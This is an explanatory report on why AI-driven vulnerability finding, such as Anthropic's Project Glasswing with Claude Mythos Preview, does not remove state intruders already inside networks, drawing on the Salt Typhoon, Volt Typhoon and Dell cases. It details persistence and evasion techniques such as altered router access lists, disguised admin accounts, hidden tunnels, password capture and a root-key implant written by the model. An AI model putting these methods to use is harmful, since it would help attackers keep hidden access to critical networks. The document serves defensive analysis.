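# Why a defender's lead in AI models does not remove state intruders who are already inside

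## What early access gives a defender, and what removing an intruder requires

Companies that build the most capable AI models can use them before anyone else. Some of these models are now very good at finding security flaws in software, so a company can use a new model on its own code, or lend it to chosen partners, and repair flaws before attackers with weaker tools find them. Early access is the use of a model by its developer or chosen partners before general release. A model lead is the period in which a defender can use a stronger model than its attackers can. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on AI for cyber defence, describes a policy in which developers would decide who gets access by weighing how capable the model is against how mature and how important the defender is.

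A lead in AI models helps a defender mainly against break-ins that have not happened yet. A state intruder, a hacking group that works for or is directed by a government, may have entered the defender's network before the lead began. It may still have hidden access, stolen passwords or a device it tampered with, and fixing the flaw that first let it in removes none of these.

The point matters most for model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the file can run the model, and nobody can recall the copy. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about how attackers might steal weights. They note that training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, an expense a thief avoids. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which they put at under half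 a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the file. The developer cannot monitor or restrict what the stolen copy does. Nevo and colleagues count one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Theft would also end the defender's lead in models, since the attacker would have the same model.

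### How an intrusion proceeds

An intruder first needs a way in, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who clicks on the wrong link. It then establishes persistence, which means using techniques that keep its access working when the owner restarts a machine, updates it or changes a password. The intruder spreads from the first machine to others, usually collecting credentials on the way, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a computer system. Finally, it steals what it came for by copying it and sending it out.

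A patch, a software update that closes a flaw, blocks entry through that flaw. It can also hinder an intruder's spread if the intruder needs the same flaw to reach other machines. It does not undo persistence or recover data the intruder has already taken.

Court papers describe how a Chinese group known as Flax Typhoon went through these stages. According to the US Justice Department, as reported in Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026), the hackers worked for Integrity Technology Group, a company with Chinese government contracts. The company used a scanning tool to probe two Taiwanese universities, one in August 2022 and the other in March 2023, and attackers broke into both networks soon afterwards. They then installed VPN software, an ordinary tool for connecting to a network remotely, so that they could come back. US and partner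 agencies add that the group uses scripts to copy out emails and credentials. If the universities had fixed their weaknesses before the scans, the attackers would have needed another way in, but fixing them a month after the break-in would have left the VPN software running. The FBI's seizure of a web domain that the software used became public in October 2026.

Much of the value of a lead in AI models depends on dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery. The Hacker News' *Dell RecoverPoint for VMs Zero-Day CVE-2026-22769 Exploited Since Mid-2024* (2026) describes a fixed administrator password that Dell had written into RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, a data-recovery product. A suspected Chinese group had been using the password since mid-2024. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, discovered this in early 2026, and Dell published a fix that February. If a defender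 with a much stronger model had found the password in January 2026, Dell could have closed the hole a few weeks sooner, but every network the group had entered in the previous year and a half would have been just as compromised. Finding it in early 2024 would have kept the group from using the password at all. Rich Reece of Mandiant thought the group was probably still active in "unpatched and remediated environments", which include networks whose owners had already applied the remedy.

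### What an intruder may already hold

A foothold is anything that lets an intruder return to a network without breaking in again. Eviction means removing all of an intruder's footholds. Most footholds are planted software, stolen credentials, or malicious changes to a device below the level its owner can easily inspect.

Planted software is the most familiar way for an intruder to stay inside. In the Dell case, the group used the fixed password to upload a small program that takes commands over the web, then used that program to install a back door called BRICKSTORM and later a newer version, GRIMBOLT, which blends in with the system's own files. These back doors are separate programs, so removing the password from the product does not delete them. Some planted software, however, exists only in a machine's memory and disappears at a restart. Installing a patch often means restarting, so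 it may remove such software by accident. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that researchers at the network company Lumen found memory-only programs when they investigated break-ins by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that targets US critical infrastructure. The same investigation found that the intruders had harvested credentials.

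An intruder with a valid password logs in as an employee would. The login exploits no flaw, so patching does not stop it. The password works until its owner changes it, and the owner has to know which passwords to change. Stolen keys pose the same problem, and the theft is harder to notice because the original key stays in place. In October 2026 Cisco's researchers described malware that copied key material out of Cisco network controllers while keeping access to them. The group behind it shares much of its infrastructure with Volt Typhoon. Updating a controller does not invalidate keys already copied from it.

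Tampering can go deeper, into firmware, the built-in software that starts a device before its operating system loads. An implant there, meaning hidden code or a hidden component that gives an intruder access, can survive a fresh installation of everything above it. Implants are hard to look for on appliances, which are sealed network devices such as routers, firewalls and mail gateways. Eclypsium, a security vendor with an interest in the matter, points out that owners cannot install the usual monitoring software on a firewall and probably cannot access the operating system underneath its control panel. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies had plans to place millions of implants, physical and digital, though the figure is old and covers only planned implants.

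### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Defenders use a model lead mostly to find and fix flaws.
2. Fixing flaws blocks new entry.
3. Some state intruders may have entered before the lead began.
4. Removing them requires complete knowledge of their access.
5. So the lead protects less than it seems to.

No single author appears to have published the argument in this form. It combines points that officials, researchers and vendors have made separately. CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows*, an article on Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that penetrated US telephone companies, comes closest to stating its core. It explains that if a company patches one access point or evicts the group, the group can often exploit other flaws or fall back on persistence mechanisms it has already put in place. That article does not discuss AI. The security vendor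 CovertSwarm does, in a blog post about Claude Mythos Preview, the flaw-finding model that Anthropic gave to selected firms in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. CovertSwarm writes that once attackers are inside, the flaw that let them in "stops mattering entirely".

Nikita Shah comes close to this conclusion from the policy side in CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace*. She worries about models like Mythos and observes that, two years on, the United States cannot confidently say that Salt Typhoon is out, but she does not connect the two points. She also mentions, without giving evidence, suggestions that China may have built something like Mythos years ago, in which case there would be no lead. For AI companies specifically, the conclusion has one outspoken advocate, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. According to NDTV's *China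 Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he puts 90% on his claim that Chinese spies already work at these companies and could cancel any American lead by theft.

Step 1, that defenders use a lead mostly to find and fix flaws, is a judgement about priorities, and current practice supports it. Anthropic's partners received Mythos for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimates that they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, Witts (2026) reports that Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in June 2026 that government teams were using the models to discover flaws that would once have taken weeks or months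 to find. But UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises joint work with the NCSC that lists threat detection and investigation, and automated response, alongside the hardening of systems. Step 1 therefore describes what defenders currently do, and a defender could instead use its lead for threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders without waiting for an alarm. The argument would then have to show that strong models are bad at threat hunting.

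Fixing flaws blocks new entry (step 2), but only entry that relies on those flaws. Mosk provides some direct evidence that it does. He finds that the probability of attackers already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% for the firms with Mythos, relative to Chinese firms. However, he can observe only the vendors' fixes, not whether customers installed them. Nevo and colleagues list 38 methods that could help an attacker get at model weights, and only seven explicitly name a software vulnerability. A company that had patched every flaw would still have to guard against the others, which include bribery, extortion, wiretaps, cracked passwords and compromised suppliers. The count doesn't show how often attackers use each method, though, and software flaws may well account for a large share of real break-ins.

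Step 3 is easy to accept in general, because state intruders do enter important networks and stay there. Nevo and colleagues write that most of the advanced groups persist for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Step 3 is hard to establish in a given case, because an outsider usually cannot tell whether such a group is in a particular network today, and the owner may not be able to either. In several of the Volt Typhoon cases, the intruders had erased or altered the logs that an investigator would use to reconstruct what they did.

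Step 4 is partly true by definition, because if eviction means removing every foothold, a single unknown one defeats it. But it overstates what defenders have to do. A defender who cannot find every foothold can replace every machine and reset every credential, whether or not there is any sign of tampering. This costs more than removing known footholds, and the defender still has to know how far the intruder got. At a large telephone company, even the search would mean forensic analysis of tens of thousands of machines, by CyberScoop's estimate, and it helps only if the searchers know what to look for. Silas Cutler, a researcher at the security firm Censys, told CyberScoop that he had not seen enough specific traces of Salt Typhoon to say that anyone had removed it properly. Defenders therefore often lack the complete knowledge that would make eviction cheaper.

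The conclusion (step 5) is a judgement of degree, and Mieke Eoyang, a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, would put the degree much lower. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* (July 2026), she argues that attackers facing such models "can't count on retaining access", because defenders will find and close ways in before anyone uses them, including back doors built in by a manufacturer. This seems right about an attacker who knows of a flaw and is saving it for later, since that attacker has nothing once the defender patches it. Her argument is much weaker for an intruder who used the flaw last year and has since collected the administrators' passwords, a case she does not take up. Her editor adds that the balance of risk may be different for owners who keep installing software patches from a Chinese supplier. On that view, the update itself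 is a possible way in.

Model weights are also much larger than most things spies steal, such as email archives or lists of passwords. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which Nevo and colleagues expect to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. They also favour interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. A company might therefore stop a theft without ever finding the intruder. It is far less certain how well this would work against someone who already holds an administrator's credentials and can perhaps switch off the monitoring.

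## Project Glasswing: what defenders did with early access to a strong model

Fixing one flaw in widely used software closes a way into every machine whose owner installs the fix. Until recently, finding such flaws took slow work by scarce experts, and a state that employed enough of them could build up a private stock of flaws. A much stronger model might let defenders find and fix those flaws in months. Claude Mythos Preview improved most at finding unknown flaws, according to the assessments cited in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

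*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests, in which the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that human reviewers and automated testing had missed for 16 years. Neither would be much use to a spy, since the first only crashes machines and Carlini and colleagues doubt that the second could easily be turned into a working attack. But a third flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, let anyone who could reach a server over the internet take complete control of it.

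Early access can also hinder some intruders who are already inside. An intruder who has taken over an ordinary user's account often must exploit another flaw to gain administrator powers. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to take that step. Fixing those flaws could leave the intruder with only the ordinary account. Mosk estimates that attackers were exploiting far fewer of the partners' flaws by the time those flaws became public, which suggests that the benefit extends to real networks.

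### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and did not release its model Mythos Preview to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could run the model on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in credits. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

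The partners' agreements originally contained confidentiality protections, but in May Anthropic loosened them so that partners could share what they found with other companies, governments and the press, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Even so, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need such tools.

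The US government also suspended all use of a successor model, Mythos 5, through an export-control directive, and later let Anthropic restore it for a set of US organisations. A defender who relies on one company's model can therefore lose the lead for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version, which costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did. Security teams can apply to use it.

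OpenAI announced a comparable programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. It combines OpenAI's Codex Security tool with its GPT-5.5 model. ITPro reports that OpenAI wants to build protections into software as developers write it, as well as search existing code for flaws. OpenAI says the model can also be used to check that fixes work. Anthropic publishes running totals for Glasswing, so readers can judge that programme in some detail.

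### From source code to a confirmed flaw

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. They ask the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. They then run many copies of the model, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. They give each copy little more instruction than to find a security vulnerability.

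Each copy of the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration attack and the steps to reproduce it. A final copy reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

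For most of the serious findings, people at one of six outside security firms reproduce the flaw and rate its severity. Staff at Anthropic or the firm then check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the software's maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after its code. Maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public. If they release a patch sooner, the details are published about 45 days later, so that owners have time to install it.

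The human check matters because the model overrates some of its findings. In an early sample of 198 reports, reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, the top two of four levels. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but rated only 1,094, or 62%, as high or critical.

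### What defenders found and what they fixed

By 22 May 2026 the roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet-services company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla's figure is more informative about defence because it counts repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' ten thousand flaws had been fixed.

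The public record is better for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November. The November figures include findings from other Claude models.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
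| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic says the bottleneck is that people cannot check, report and repair flaws as fast as the models find them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

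In May Anthropic said the number of patches was low because the 90-day window had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. By November the first reason explained much less. Even if all 629 patches belonged to the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would have had no known fix more than five months later. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, since some reports were mistaken or described flaws that maintainers chose to leave alone.

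Outside observers have been harsher. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details, and he called the data "fishy". In November the security firm VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes this number from entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which it knows of a patch. Both figures are less than 2% of 37,966.

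Duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which looks mostly like a correction to Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck is less convincing on this point, because it takes the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

VulnCheck has a stronger point about the quality of the reports. Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without that review. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects that also leaves the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck found that the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports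 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. One project is a small sample, but each bad report takes maintainers' time away from real flaws.

The bottleneck is much less severe for companies that repair their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a much larger number for Anthropic's own systems. An AI company trying to protect its model weights is therefore in a better position than the open-source totals suggest, although it also runs a lot of open-source software that it must wait for others to fix.

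VulnCheck also found that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it concludes that the danger has been exaggerated. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time, which is the programme's purpose. The count might also miss a state group that used a flaw quietly against a few targets.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

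The FreeBSD flaw shows what a patch can and cannot fix. The 17-year-old flaw was in the part of the system that shares files over a network. When another computer identifies itself, the faulty code copies part of that computer's message into a reserved area of memory. The area has room for 96 more bytes, but the code accepts up to 400, so as many as 304 bytes can spill into the memory beyond it. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can take control of the machine. Compilers often insert a guard value that catches this kind of overflow, but FreeBSD's settings left it out here because of how a programmer had declared the memory area.

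Mythos Preview found the flaw after scanning hundreds of files for several hours, with no help after the initial request. It also wrote a working attack, split into six network messages because the attack was too large for one. The first five place data in the machine's memory. The sixth adds the attacker's key to the file that lists the digital keys allowed to log in as root, the account with full control of the machine.

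After Anthropic reported the flaw, FreeBSD's developers fixed it, and it is now publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-4747. Each owner of an affected server then has to install the update and restart the machine before the six messages stop working on it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the developers release a fix, and it cautions that this doesn't mean owners have installed it.

Suppose a state intruder had found the same flaw a year earlier and used the same attack, though there is no public evidence that anyone did. The update would replace the faulty code but leave the list of keys unchanged, because that list is part of the owner's configuration. The intruder's key would still be on it, so the intruder could log in through the ordinary remote-access service, as an administrator would, even though the server's update records would correctly show that the flaw was gone.

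An owner who opens the file and recognises every legitimate key will spot the extra line and can delete it in seconds, but that may not be enough. An intruder who had full control of the server for a year could have copied its files, collected passwords for other machines and installed a second way in, and could even have deleted the extra key afterwards. To find out, the owner has to investigate the server and everything it connects to, which is a separate job from installing the update.

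One of the two flaws that VulnCheck lists as exploited is a simpler example of the same problem. It was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. A patch stops further access, but anyone who copied the database earlier still has the copy, including any keys or passwords in it that still work.

### How long the lead lasts

The best public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, examines GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found the older closed model that each one matched and counted the months between their release dates. It concluded that the Chinese models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with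 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on these tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The second kind was a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as a model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and not among the strongest of its time, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks may exceed the top of AISI's range.

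The closed models that the Chinese ones matched in these comparisons came out in February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. If the same lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. A later test suggests a longer wait. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but still far behind the leading US models. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

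The tests may also make the gap look larger or smaller than it is, because the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which it thinks slightly understates their ability. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with the weaker model can afford many more attempts.

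A state may also have better tools than the open-weight models. Its companies can use their own models before releasing them, as Anthropic does, and its spies may obtain someone else's. People without permission were using Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. If a state intruder had the same access, the defender would have no lead. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a contractor's employee guessed the model's online location, partly from information leaked in another company's breach, and shared the access with colleagues. The group reportedly used it only for harmless tasks such as building websites.

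Even a lead of 4 to 7 months is short compared with the time repairs take. Under the usual rule, up to 135 days (about four and a half months) can pass between the report of a flaw and the publication of its details. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. Once attackers have a model that can do this, owners who are slow to install patches will be in more danger.

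A longer lead gives defenders time to fix more flaws, and each stronger model may start a new lead. For victims of an earlier break-in, such as those in the Dell case, when the lead began matters more than how long it lasts.

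## Salt Typhoon: telephone companies that could not confirm the intruders were gone

In late spring 2024, US officials began investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers inside US telephone networks. The group had broken in well before any company had a model like Mythos Preview, so a later lead in AI models could help only by making the hackers easier to remove. By early 2026, carriers, officials and a leading senator still disagreed about whether the group had gone.

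### Whom the group reached and what it took

US officials have alleged that the hackers targeted nine telephone companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried in November 2026. Other counts are much higher. Politico put the number at up to 80 telephone and internet providers, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (December 2024). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (August 2026), a summary of press reports, puts the number of compromised companies in the hundreds, including Viasat, Charter and Windstream. These counts probably measure different things, since hackers can target a company without getting in, and the larger counts may include firms outside the United States. Michael Machtinger, the FBI's deputy assistant director for cyber intelligence, estimates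 in CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) that the intrusions have affected more than 80 countries.

Most of what the group took was call records, which show who contacted whom. A senior FBI official told reporters that most of the people whose records were taken were probably in the Washington area. The group also accessed the private communications of a much smaller number of people, mostly in government or politics, according to a US agency statement quoted by SecurityWeek. Axios lists Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris and their associates among the reported targets. Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025) describes a broader power to monitor virtually every phone call. The group may have had that power, because it controlled equipment that carries everyone's calls, but officials have described it listening only to selected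 people.

The agencies also found that the group had copied information about US law enforcement requests made under court orders. Telephone companies keep special systems for wiretaps, and a foreign intelligence service that sees the requests may learn which of its own people the FBI is watching, information it would keep even after being removed from the network.

### Entry through flaws that were already public

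The most detailed public account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (usually cited as AA25-239A), an advisory that the US National Security Agency published in August 2025 with other US agencies and partners from 12 other countries. The agencies do not adopt the name Salt Typhoon. They write that the activity "partially overlaps" with what security firms track under that name and several others, so some of it may come from related groups. They link the activity, which goes back to at least 2021, to three Chinese companies that sell services to units of the army and the Ministry of State Security.

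The group mostly broke in through publicly known flaws. One, from 2018, was in a Cisco feature for setting up new network equipment. Another, from 2023, let an attacker bypass the login on a Cisco router's web page and create an administrator account. The attacker could then use a related flaw to run commands with full control of the router. The agencies also list flaws in products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. They had not seen the group use a flaw that was still unknown to the manufacturer. They also mention routers with "cisco" as both the username and the password.

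This weakens the case that a lead in finding flaws would protect such companies, because the carriers needed to repair or switch off equipment with flaws already well known in the industry. Machtinger similarly said in February 2026 that the most basic weaknesses still provide the entry points. However, the agencies call the group's methods of first entry a "critical information gap". In many cases investigators do not know how the group got in, so they cannot rule out unknown flaws.

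### How altered routers kept the access open

A router passes traffic between networks, and its owner controls it through a stored configuration that sets who may log in and where traffic should go. Salt Typhoon changed these configurations. Many routers keep numbered lists of the addresses allowed to connect to them, and the group added its own addresses, usually to list 20, or to list 50 or 10 if the owner was already using 20.

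The group also switched on remote-login services and moved them to unusual ports, which monitoring tools were less likely to check. (A port is a numbered channel on which a device accepts connections.) In some cases it added its own digital keys to a login service that was already running, as the FreeBSD attack that Mythos Preview wrote also did. On one family of large Cisco routers, it started a second login service that is off by default and created a user called "cisco" with administrator rights. An engineer skimming the router's accounts could easily mistake that user for one the manufacturer had created.

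The group hid its traffic in tunnels, which wrap one stream of data inside another. Network engineers use tunnels every day, and the agencies presume that the group chose types that would look normal on each network. Some of the tunnels also made the group's commands appear in the router's records to come from a local address. The group ran its tools in a separate Linux environment that many Cisco devices provide and owners rarely watch closely, and it could delete the whole environment afterwards. It also cleared logs and sometimes restored the earlier configuration to hide its changes.

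The intruders made almost all of these changes with ordinary features of the equipment, so a software update doesn't remove them, just as it wouldn't remove the extra key in the FreeBSD example. To find an added address, the owner has to compare the settings on every router with a trustworthy record of what they should be. The agencies recommend doing this and also checking each router's built-in software against the manufacturer's published values. These checks require a complete list of the owner's routers and a copy of their settings from before the break-in.

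The group used routers it had broken into to collect administrators' passwords, which may open hundreds of other routers that never had a flaw. When an administrator logs in to a router, the router often asks a central server whether to accept the login. A common system for this, TACACS+, encrypts the exchange with a secret that the router and the server share. The group captured this traffic with the router's own recording function and sent out the recording. In at least one case, the router stored the shared secret in an old Cisco format that anyone can reverse, so someone who had copied the configuration could recover the secret, decrypt the recording and read the passwords. The group could also capture passwords by making a router send its login checks to a server the group controlled.

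### Trusted links between carriers

Telephone and internet companies connect their networks through direct links so that their customers can reach each other, and the equipment on each side usually trusts what comes across to some degree. The agencies describe the group using such links, between providers and between a provider and its customers, to move from one company to the next. The group would break into a router whose owner was of no interest to Chinese intelligence if the router offered a route to someone who was.

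In November 2024 T-Mobile announced that attackers had tried to enter its systems from the network of a business partner, a wireline provider (a company that runs fixed lines). T-Mobile may have had no flaw of its own for the attackers to exploit at that point.

The intruders also send stolen data out over these links. Many providers put few limits on the kinds of traffic they accept from one another, and the agencies think this makes the theft easier to hide, especially where traffic is already heavy.

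A June 2022 report commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, described "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. It identified international links between carriers as a way for attackers to gain "trusted" access. CNA reports that, according to Bloomberg, CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards before the break-ins. Congress might not have used the time, but the agency knew of the danger two years before the public heard of Salt Typhoon.

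A carrier can remove every foothold on its own equipment and still have a working, trusted link to another company's network where the group remains. The agencies add that if one company starts to remove the group, the group may notice and hide itself better in other companies' networks.

### Conflicting statements about whether the group is gone

The main public statements, with their dates, are hard to reconcile at first sight.

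| Date | Who spoke | What they claimed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2024 | T-Mobile | It did not see these or other attackers in its systems "at this time" | T-Mobile |
| 3 December 2024 | Senior FBI and CISA officials | The group was still inside US networks, and they had no timeline for removing it | Axios |
| After the campaign became public | AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and others | They had removed the group or "contained" the incident | CyberScoop |
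| 12 December 2025 | Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee | "I believe they're still inside", though parts of the government think otherwise | Washington Examiner |
| 19 February 2026 | Michael Machtinger, FBI | The threat from the group was "still very, very much ongoing" | CyberScoop |

Much of the conflict comes from the difference between containment and eviction. A company has contained an intruder when the intruder can no longer spread, receive commands or send data out, but has evicted it only when no foothold remains.

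Suppose a carrier blocks all traffic to and from the outside addresses the hackers use. The hackers are cut off for now, but the account called "cisco" and the extra keys are still on the carrier's routers. The hackers can log in again if they return from an address the carrier has not blocked or through a partner's network. The carrier can therefore truthfully announce that it has contained the incident, while an FBI official can truthfully say that the group still has access.

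A carrier makes a strong claim when it says it has removed Salt Typhoon. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop complained that the companies' statements were full of legal language and described only a single moment. The statements aren't necessarily false, but their exact wording matters because carriers also have customers to reassure and lawsuits to worry about.

The officials who briefed reporters in December 2024 were describing the industry as a whole. One said that the companies that had worked with the government longest were furthest along in removing the hackers. The claim that hackers were still inside US networks could therefore be true even if one or two of the large carriers had already removed them. The officials also admitted that they did not yet know the full extent of the break-ins.

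The disagreement that Warner described a year later seems to be about how to interpret a lack of evidence. Some of his sources in government reported no "recent evidence of exfiltrating information", meaning no recent sign of data leaving. That would be expected if the group were gone, but also if the carriers had contained it, if it had decided to wait, or if it was sending data out unnoticed through busy links. Two agencies can therefore agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions. Warner's own view is that those who believe the group is out "have not shown us". He gave no public evidence that it is still inside, and he was also arguing for a more aggressive US cyber policy, which a continuing intrusion would support.

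Machtinger's remark is the latest official position, but it was about the threat from Salt Typhoon and Chinese intelligence in general, in many countries. He did not say whether the group was still in any particular US carrier. He credited the companies that came to the government early with the most success in "mitigating the impact", which could describe containing the intruders at least as well as removing them.

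No US regulator has a settled rule for checking that intruders have left a telephone network. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, interpreted an older law as requiring carriers to protect their networks and to verify each year that they had cybersecurity plans. It reversed this in November 2025, calling the earlier legal analysis flawed and the requirements ineffective. The plans would not have proved that any intruder was gone, but they would have given the regulator something to examine. In December 2024, Lewis (2024) told a Senate committee that it was premature to say what, if anything, the Chinese had left behind in the networks. Nothing the government has published since then settles that question.

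### Why removal was hard

The agencies recommend that companies learn the full extent of the intruders' access before removing any of it, then remove everything at the same time, as US agencies also advised after the SolarWinds intrusions. They found that the group keeps several ways into a network and often breaks into mail servers or administrators' computers to watch for signs that someone has noticed it. Deleting one suspicious account may alert the group, which can then strengthen its access elsewhere. The agencies also advise companies to keep their plans off any systems the group may be reading.

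The group can keep stealing data while the company waits and investigates. In December 2024, US officials dealt with this partly by advising government employees to use encrypted services for calls and messages. Encryption leaves intruders less to read, but it does not remove them from the network, and it does little to protect call records, which the telephone company itself creates.

Finding the full extent of an intrusion is slow in a network of tens of thousands of machines. Gentry Lane, whose company Nemesis Global sells a defence platform for critical infrastructure, says tools that automatically examine the memory of so many machines are fairly new and not widely available. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the labour involved is not in dispute.

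The carriers also grew by buying each other. Each purchase brought in another company's equipment, and some networks now range from copper wires to the newest mobile systems. Laura Galante, who led the US government's centre for cyber threat intelligence until January 2025, said that a company which buys another also acquires its security weaknesses. If a carrier forgets it owns a router, it cannot check that router's settings. In December 2024, CISA and the FBI advised carriers to, among other things, keep an inventory of all their devices, keep logs of network activity and change default passwords, which suggests that some carriers were not already doing so.

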